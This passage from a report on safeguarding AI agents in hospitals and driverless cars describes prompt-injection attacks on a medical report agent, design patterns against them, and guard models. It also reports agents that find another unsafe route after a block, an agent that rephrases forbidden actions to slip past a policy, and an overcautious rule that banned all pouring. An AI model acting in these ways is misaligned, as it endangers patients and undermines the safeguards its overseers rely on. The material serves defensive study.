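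A hospital can still turn parts of the decision into rules, such as a maximum dose, a list of allergies or the list of drugs that Utah's prescription service may renew. These rules can stop an order for ten times the normal dose, but not a normal dose that is wrong for the patient because it was based on an out-of-date kidney test.

A vague rule made strict enough for a computer can also block too much. When Wang and colleagues asked o1 to enforce "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A similar clinical rule might withhold a dangerous drug from patients who need it.

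### What happens after a block

When a safeguard blocks an unsafe action, the agent may look for another way to complete the task. An airline agent that can't issue an improper refund might give the customer an improper travel credit instead. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to do them. Only one study supports this result, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims. The result is still a good reason to count safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

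A moving car can't wait while an agent generates another plan. A fallback controller, a small separate program, can take over when a monitor rejects the agent's plan. It might only brake smoothly and keep the car in its lane, which makes it much easier to test than a language model. The monitor has to hand over control while there is still room to stop. At 50 kilometers an hour with a half-second delay, the calculated stopping distance is about 21 meters, so rejecting the plan 15 meters from an obstacle would be too late.

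The fallback fails when its one action is wrong for the situation. For example, stopping in the fast lane was one of the eight violations in the AgentSpec test. In a hospital, the simplest fallback is to place no order and call a clinician. This does little harm if the order was for a vitamin, but could be dangerous if the patient urgently needs an antibiotic and nobody answers.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

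A developer can also design an agent to limit what planted text can make it do, without trying to recognize the text as an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service agent could send a link to an order this way, but the dosing agent couldn't work without reading a laboratory result.

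In a less strict design, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the dosing agent has already decided to fetch a weight and a kidney result and then calculate a dose, a sentence in a referral letter can't make it order a different drug, but it might still change the kidney value used in the calculation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's calendar to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a new recipient, but it can change the message. A related design, in which the model writes a complete program in advance, has the same weakness.

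Two other designs use a separate model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The model that has tools never sees that text. Ordinary software passes results between the two models and can require a particular format, such as a single number. If each document also gets its own reader, a malicious one can't affect how the agent reads the others.

The sixth design deletes the user's words once the agent no longer needs them. The paper applies it to two medical chatbots, one that answers questions about medication leaflets and one that helps with diagnosis. Suppose a patient asks how often to take a painkiller and adds an instruction to recommend a double dose, perhaps by pasting text from a website. The chatbot could turn the question into a search of the leaflet, delete the message, and answer from the leaflet alone.

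Nothing in the message, including the instruction, would then affect the answer. For example, if the patient had mentioned being pregnant, the chatbot might leave out the most important warning. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they reworded patients' questions neutrally.

All six designs make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. The designs therefore suit an agent with one narrow job better than one that handles any request from hospital staff.

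### A redesigned hospital application

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested several of these restrictions on an application that writes medical reports, including reports on Covid-19 patients with chest X-rays, using synthetic patient records. In the original version, one agent had access to every tool and used the same conversation for all users. It also built its input from data held on the user's side, which the user could change.

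The redesign follows TRiSM, a framework from the research company Gartner for managing AI risk. It divides the work among four agents and gives each only the tools and data it needs. It also builds the input on the server and screens requests for suspicious text.

Kearns tried 20 attacks through each of three routes on five small commercial models. Planting text in retrieved X-ray records worked 31 percent of the time against the original and 10 percent against the redesign. Planting it in free-text fields worked 42 percent of the time against the original and 25 percent against the redesign. Changing the request on the user's side worked 59 percent of the time against the original, and the redesign removes that route. The next table groups the attacks through the first two routes by their goal.

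| Attacker's goal | Attempts per version | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0.0% |

The restrictions worked well against attacks that relied on something the agent didn't need, such as an extra tool. They did little against false diagnoses planted in free-text fields, because an agent that writes reports has to read clinical notes and state a diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Two false notes that looked like a physician's instructions worked on all five models in both versions.

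The screening program gave each request a risk score:

risk = 0.65s + 0.35u + w

Here s is the similarity to 55 known attack phrases, u measures how unusual the text is, and w adds at most 0.6 for suspicious keywords. The program capped the score at 1 and rejected requests that scored 0.70 or more. A false clinical note with s = 0.5, u = 0.3 and no suspicious keywords would score 0.43 and get through. The program rejected only two of the 20 free-text attacks, both of which used blunt phrases about overriding instructions.

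It rejected no legitimate requests in 400 runs, but the runs covered only two types of report, so they are weaker evidence than 400 varied requests. The redesign raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5 to 86.5 percent. Depending on the model, the typical wait grew by 7 to 22 seconds for ordinary reports and by 5 to 72 seconds for Covid-19 reports. A hospital can probably accept that delay for a written report.

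A well-built application would probably gain less from the same changes, because the original application had basic security flaws. Kearns alone wrote the attacks, built the defenses and scored the results, and didn't adapt the attacks to the finished redesign.

Kearns suggests protecting the diagnosis by having ordinary software copy the X-ray analysis program's result into the report after the language model finishes writing. Planted text could then no longer change that result. Nobody has tested this yet. It would help only where a trusted tool produces the answer, and no such tool exists for most clinical judgments.

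### Models that check other models

A guard model can apply rules written in ordinary language. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for the health-record agent EHRAgent. The guard reads the hospital's access rules, the user's role, the question and EHRAgent's code. It writes a short program that compares the tables the code needs with those the user may read, and ordinary software runs that program.

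The researchers tested this on 316 requests from physicians, nurses and administrators, 162 of which the guard should have refused. Miculicich and colleagues later used the same benchmark for VeriGuard. The table compares three ways of enforcing the rules with GPT-4. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Forbidden requests let through | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|
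| Rules added to EHRAgent's own instructions | 15 of 162 | 45 of 154 |
| GPT-4 judges each request directly | 0 of 162 | 8 of 154 |
| GuardAgent | 4 of 162 | 0 of 154 |

GuardAgent had the highest accuracy, but only the simpler judge blocked every forbidden request. A hospital most worried about leaks might prefer the simpler judge, even though it wrongly refused eight requests. Adding the rules to EHRAgent's own instructions worked much worse. EHRAgent then correctly answered only 3.2 percent of the allowed questions, down from 100 percent.

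The guard did less well on rules for a web-browsing agent, such as a ban on renting a car without a driver's license. With GPT-4, it missed 20 of 100 violations. Those rules require the guard to recognize what kind of task the user wants, while the hospital rules only require it to compare two lists. Rules can also be written incorrectly. As printed in the paper's appendix, one instruction requires passengers to be unvaccinated before they can book a flight, which is the opposite of the intended rule.

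Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent takes about as long to run as the agent it checks. If GuardAgent's program contains an error, each round of repairs adds about 15 seconds on the hospital task. That delay is tolerable for a database question but far too long for steering a car.

The test covered only users who openly asked for data they weren't allowed to see, not attacks. Text that an attacker plants in an agent's inputs or outputs could mislead the guard that reads them, as well as the agent. To control access to data, a hospital can more simply run the agent with the user's own database permissions, so that the database refuses access to forbidden tables whatever code the agent writes.

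### Cleaning up camera images

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the images that a driving model receives. A network tries to reconstruct each image, and large errors suggest tampering. If the errors cluster in one place, the filter treats them as a sign of an adversarial patch and covers it in gray. If they are spread across the image, the filter treats them as a sign of a digital attack and may add words to the model's instructions to redirect its attention.

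On driving videos, the filter sorted images into clean, patched and digitally altered with 71.9 percent accuracy. It raised the model's average score from 52.5 to 56.3 out of 100 in the patch tests and from 43.7 to 44.8 in the digital tests. The abstract reports an improvement of 4.89 percent, which is the sum of these two gains (3.83 and 1.06). The filter also lowered some scores. Under the strongest digital attack, the score on questions about traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8.

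Adding the corrective words slowed the model from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second, or from about 2.2 to 2.3 seconds per frame. The extra tenth of a second would use up NVIDIA's entire 100-millisecond limit for a driving plan. Peng and colleagues tested answers to questions about images, not driving, so their results can't show whether the filter prevents crashes. Covering a patch can also hide whatever is behind it, such as part of a road sign.

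### What the tests leave out

The next table compares the published results for four of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect | Legitimate requests blocked | Added delay | Attacker adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, driving | Prevented all 8 known violations | Not reported | Not reported | No attacks tested |
| GuardAgent, health records | Caught 158 of 162 forbidden requests | 0 of 154 | About the agent's own running time | No attacks tested |
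| Redesigned workflow (Kearns) | Cut attack success from 36.5% to 17.5% | 0 in 400 runs | 5 to 72 seconds | No |
| NutVLM | Raised answer scores by 1.1 to 3.8 points | Not reported | About 0.1 seconds per frame | No |

The last column matters most for security. Peng and colleagues call their main attack adaptive, but its designers adapted it to driving models, not to this filter. An attacker who can study a defense usually does better, as Sakib and colleagues found with their own medical defense. The table's results are therefore better evidence of protection against accidents and ready-made attacks than against someone targeting a particular hospital or carmaker.

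### When a clinician reviews wrong advice

A person can notice things that no rule or guard model covers. A nurse may remember that two patients swapped beds, and a driver may see a child behind a parked car. Utah relied on this strong argument for human review when it refused to suspend its prescription pilot. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Kearns adds that a report with a planted diagnosis looks like any other report.

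Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested its effect in a randomized trial with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the advice they received came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in very old patients.

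Without advice, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. Good advice raised this by about 3 percentage points, and biased advice lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used didn't clearly protect them from the biased advice, even when those parts had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

The model was an image-based prediction system, not a language-model agent, and the clinicians were judging written cases rather than treating patients. They didn't always follow the bad advice, so human judgment provided some protection. But they did worse with biased advice than with no advice, so a reviewer isn't a fully independent check on the model.

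The reviewer's accuracy can make a large difference. In the earlier dosing example, the nurse missed one error in ten, and one answer in 500 was wrong and uncaught. If the nurse missed 38 percent of errors, roughly the share of judgments the clinicians got wrong with biased advice, about one answer in 130 would be wrong and uncaught. This is only an illustration, because diagnosing a patient isn't the same task as checking a dose.

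### When a driver or remote assistant has to step in

A driver who has stopped paying attention needs time to understand the road again. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been busy with something else. At that speed, a car travels about 60 meters in 2 seconds and 800 meters in 26. Drivers may respond faster in an emergency, but taking the wheel quickly doesn't ensure that they choose the right maneuver.

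Driverless taxis have no driver to alert. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) explains that the company's cars can request help from a remote worker in an unusual situation, such as a blocked road. The worker answers questions or suggests a path, while the car's own software keeps driving. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for an answer.

Remote workers can also make mistakes. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction, according to the Forbes article *Waymo Runs A Red Light And The Difference Between Humans And Robots*. A moped rider fell but did not hit the car.

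### How much time a person has

| Situation | Time to intervene | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Car 10 meters from a crosswalk at 30 km/h | 0.6 seconds before it must brake | The road, if already watching |
| Car asks its driver to take over | As long as the car can keep driving safely | The road, after regaining awareness of it |
| Car asks a remote worker for help | As long as the car can wait safely | Camera images and the car's question |
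| Agent drafts a discharge summary | Until the physician signs it | The patient's notes and the patient |
| Agent sends an order to the pharmacy | Until someone gives the patient the drug | The order and the record |
| Chatbot advises a patient | None before the patient reads it | Nothing, unless someone reviews replies first |

If the car needs five meters to stop, as in the first row, a person has five meters in which to react. Even Eriksson and Stanton's fastest driver would have reacted too late, so counting the driver as a safeguard in that situation would be misleading.

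Clinical work usually allows more time, so the argument for human review is much stronger there. A physician who spends eight minutes on a discharge summary can look up a doubtful result. But this time helps only if the physician checks the original records, because the agent's draft may leave out the fact that would have revealed the error.

Human review is therefore not enough to make every agent safe. It can make a drafting agent considerably safer when the reviewer has the original information, enough time and the authority to reject the draft. It does little when a car is about to hit someone, and it can't help a patient who acts on a chatbot's advice without consulting anyone. A hospital that relies on review can measure how well it works by putting known errors into test drafts and counting how many its staff catch on a normal working day.

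## What regulators and safety standards ask for before use

Before putting an agent on the road or in a clinic, a company has to convince somebody else that its safeguards are good enough. Fixed tests, such as crash tests for car bodies, work for many products but suit agents poorly, because an agent receives requests that no tester listed and may answer the same request differently the next day. Some regulators and standards therefore call for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

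### A safety case for a narrow agent

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to renew prescriptions for ten blood-pressure drugs. A short version of its safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 renewal in 10,000 is a dangerous mistake |
| Operating limits | Adults, ten listed drugs, unchanged dose, kidney test within the past year |
| Hazards | Wrong patient, outdated test result, a drug that another doctor stopped, a planted instruction in a letter, a symptom the patient didn't mention |
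| Barriers | Separate software accepts only a drug and dose already on the patient's current list, and reads test results directly from the laboratory |
| Evidence | Inspection of that software, tests on past renewals, an outside attack on the whole system |
| Monitoring | A pharmacist checks a random sample, and the clinic stops the agent after any dangerous renewal until it finds the cause |

Different hazards need different evidence. By inspecting the software that issues prescriptions, engineers can show that the agent can't change a dose, whatever the language model writes. Nothing comparable prevents the agent from renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped because of a new symptom. For that hazard the clinic needs statistics. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 checked renewals without a failure. If the clinic can't collect that many,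 it can make a narrower claim, for example that the agent is safe when a pharmacist approves each renewal.

The clinic also has to repeat the affected tests after any change to the agent. Monitoring data collected after release is easy to misread, as Pan and colleagues show. They examined 479 occasions from 2017 to 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies in California left automated mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2 percent a month, but the fall could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the events being more uneven than a simple model of random events predicts. A clinic that sees fewer bad renewals three months in a row could likewise mistake chance for improvement.

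### An unsafe component in a safe system

The clinic doesn't claim in its case that the language model is safe. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of argument by comparing agents with human workers. Safety engineers distinguish two ways of dealing with human error. In the person approach, an organization blames and retrains whoever made the mistake. In the system approach, it assumes that people will make mistakes and changes their surroundings so that fewer mistakes cause harm.

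Bellay and colleagues match twelve well-known causes of human error to causes of agent error. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the model can process. In one of their examples, a tool labeled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because its choice was reasonable given the label. Somebody has to correct the label or remove the tool.

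One position paper proposes several controls. Specialized agents can handle data-heavy subtasks so that the main agent doesn't lose track of its instructions. The agent can work out the consequences of a plan before acting, and a critic agent can look for steps that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. If the agent's outputs are written in a restricted language, other software can verify them. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how much any control helps.

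It also doesn't discuss whether the checks fail independently of the agent, and the argument depends on that:

P(harm) = P(agent errs) × P(barrier misses the error, given that the agent erred)

If the agent errs in one renewal in 100 and the barrier misses one in 100 of those errors, a dangerous renewal gets through once in 10,000 renewals. If the barrier is a second copy of the same model and misses half of those errors, the rate rises to one in 200. The critic agent and the step that predicts consequences both carry this risk, because they may rely on the same model. Bellay and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may reject a forbidden action and then rephrase it until it no longer recognizes the conflict with policy.

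Their restricted language is more promising, since ordinary software can do the checking. Pan and colleagues call more directly for a control point that every consequential action must pass and that the agent can't disable or alter. The data used at the control point must also be independent of the agent, because a dose limit in separate software gives little protection if the agent supplies the patient's weight.

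### What the automotive standards cover

For self-driving cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. It grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera model that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

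UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a crash rate or test score that a car must meet.

Bad steering by a vision-language-action model falls mainly under ISO 21448 when no part is broken. None of the three standards requires the model to give the same output twice, but varying outputs make the evidence harder to gather. A developer has to repeat each scenario many times, report the failure rate, and keep the model version fixed while testing. ISO 26262 allows the strictest requirements to fall on a separate, simpler component, as long as that component and the model are sufficiently independent. An emergency brake with its own radar could be that component.

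Attacks fall under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. A billboard designed to cause driving errors is hard to classify because nobody breaks into the car's computers. A carmaker could treat it as a security threat or as a weakness in perception, so it should specify in its safety case which team is responsible.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts with the same requirements for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations on the subject. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including Japan and the EU countries, accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada.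 Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the second text as a non-binding template that each country can choose to adopt into its own law.

No. 185 isn't in force yet, although the press reported the rules as adopted. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's members object within six months. The agreement has 62 members, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would stop the regulation. This is unlikely, since the members who voted in June were unanimous. An official told AFP, the newspaper's source, that he expected the rules to apply from January 2027.

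The rules cover cars that do all the driving in stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. A manufacturer has to:

- run an audited safety management system
- define the roads, weather and speeds for which it designed the system
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- submit a safety case
- record safety data and report serious events after release

The authority can inspect the evidence and ask for demonstrations or more tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology.

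An automated driving system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance listed on GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle rules, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. Two companies could then choose different baselines, and the authority would have to judge whether each was strict enough.

Japan has asked whether models that go straight from sensor data to driving decisions need separate rules. Its October 2026 paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three problems: limited visibility into the model's decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to sort out these issues before considering amendments. Until then, a car with a model whose behavior varies can seek approval like any other, but the authority would learn little from a single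 successful track test. Investigators would also need the exact model version and sensor data to replay a crash.

The Netherlands suggests auditing how companies manage AI, partly so that authorities don't have to re-approve every model update. But a good development process can still produce a bad update. Britain has found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment. It also warns that approving a driving system separately from the car could let a supplier withhold information, which matters to a carmaker that buys its model from another company.

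National systems differ outside the UN rules. The United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own cars. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

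### When an agent is a medical device in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016, the law has exempted software that supports clinicians if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work with medical information such as notes and guidelines. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional and let that person review the basis of each one independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

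In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the previous version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally didn't meet the conditions. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table applies the conditions to several kinds of agent. Its entries are interpretations of the law, not FDA decisions.

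| Agent | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Books appointments | Not a device |
| Suggests drugs to a physician and shows the records and guidelines behind each | Exempt, if the physician can really check them |
| Reads X-rays | Device |
| Tells a patient which treatment to take | Device |
| Decides on a drug and orders it without review | Device |

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because the reason it gives for a recommendation can be convincing even if that reason played no part in producing the recommendation. NVIDIA's driving model sometimes gave such reasons for its trajectories. A physician can check the cited test result and guideline but can't check how the model weighed them.

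A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated reviews by having the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, explains how the company will test them and assesses their risks. A company could use one to add a new laboratory format to an agent. It would be much harder to plan for an outside supplier replacing the underlying model, because the company can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The company could instead keep using the old version until it had tested the new one.

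### The legal basis of Utah's prescription pilot

Utah made its agreement with Doctronic under a 2024 state law that lets the state's AI office relax enforcement of state rules for a company during a trial. The agreement limits which prescriptions the system may renew and has physicians review its first decisions before they take effect. When the pilot began in January 2026, Politico reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. Even if they found no errors in a class, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2 percent.

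A state can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still decide that the system is a medical device. The exemption for decision support is easier to claim while a physician reviews each renewal beforehand. Once physicians review renewals only afterwards, no professional is using the software's recommendation to make the decision, and the exemption's third and fourth conditions become hard to meet.

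### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. They must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and resistant to attack. A clinical agent can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, as most software that guides diagnosis or treatment does. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes sorting emergency patients, ranking emergency calls and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. An agent that only books routine appointments would usually not be high-risk.

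The law treats cars differently. An AI safety component in an approved vehicle can count as high-risk, but most of the act's duties don't apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is on the act's list of high-risk uses.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

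| High-risk route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Medical device law still applies during the delay, so a diagnostic agent needs certification. The delay reduces protection more for listed uses that aren't medical devices.

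### Dialogue agents in other fields

An agent that handles refunds or hotel bookings generally needs no approval in the EU or the United States. EU law requires that people be clearly able to tell they are dealing with AI. US consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and some states add rules for particular uses. California, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

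Most of these duties take effect after something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot and ordered it to pay. A refund can make up for that kind of harm, but not for the harm caused when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

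### Whether anyone has to attack the agent first

None of these regimes sets an attack success rate above which a company may not release an agent.

| Regime | Red-teaming | Who does it | What stops release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive standards | Security testing, with no set method for language models | The manufacturer, with independent assessment under UL 4600 | Nothing by themselves, unless a law or contract requires them |
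| UN rules for cars | Security testing under a separate regulation, No. 155 | The manufacturer, with checks by the authority | The authority rejects the safety case or the security evidence |
| US cars | No general requirement | The manufacturer, if it chooses | No prior approval, though NHTSA can order a recall |
| FDA devices | Guidance calls for security tests, including attempted break-ins | The manufacturer or a testing firm | The FDA refuses clearance or approval |
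| EU high-risk AI | Resistance to attack, with no set method | The provider, with an outside certifier for many medical devices | The system fails its conformity assessment |
| Most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Adversarial testing required by name | The model's developer | No fixed result |
| Other dialogue agents | No general requirement | The company, if it chooses | No prior approval |

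Utah's pilot doesn't fit easily into the table because the state relies on physician review. The EU's explicit duty falls on the model's developer, who doesn't know which hospital database or booking tool a customer will connect. Many successful attacks on agents went through such connections. A regulator could close this gap by requiring that an outside team attack the complete system, with the tools and permissions it will have in service, and that the company state in advance which results would stop the release.

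### Stricter approval and the cost of delay

Requiring more evidence before release protects people who never agreed to take part in a trial, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. It also gives companies a reason to look for failures even when they would prefer not to find any. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the UN rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

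Delaying a system's release can also kill people. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars could do a tenth of the driving with 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Each year of delay would then result in 800 more deaths, though releasing the cars would cause 800 more deaths a year if their death rate turned out to be 20 percent higher instead. The harm from delay is harder to count in healthcare, but a patient who runs out of a blood-pressure drug while waiting for a renewal is also at risk.

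Developers can't test a driving system enough before release to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a system would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. The Korea Herald reports that China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, the whole fleet would take about a year to cover that distance, and a single system would take longer because the cars don't all run the same software.

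Safety can be assessed sooner from less serious events. A European Commission study, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the records came from human drivers, and an automated car may crash without following too closely first.

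The case for waiting is strongest when an agent can cause irreversible harm and no independent safeguard can stop it. This applies to an agent that orders new drugs on its own and to a driving model that can override the emergency brake. Where a safeguard exists, a small release with reported failures and a fixed stopping rule can produce evidence that no laboratory test would. The company shouldn't be the only one to decide when to expand the release. In Utah, for example, the state could make the move to after-the-fact review depend on an error rate measured by physicians outside Doctronic.
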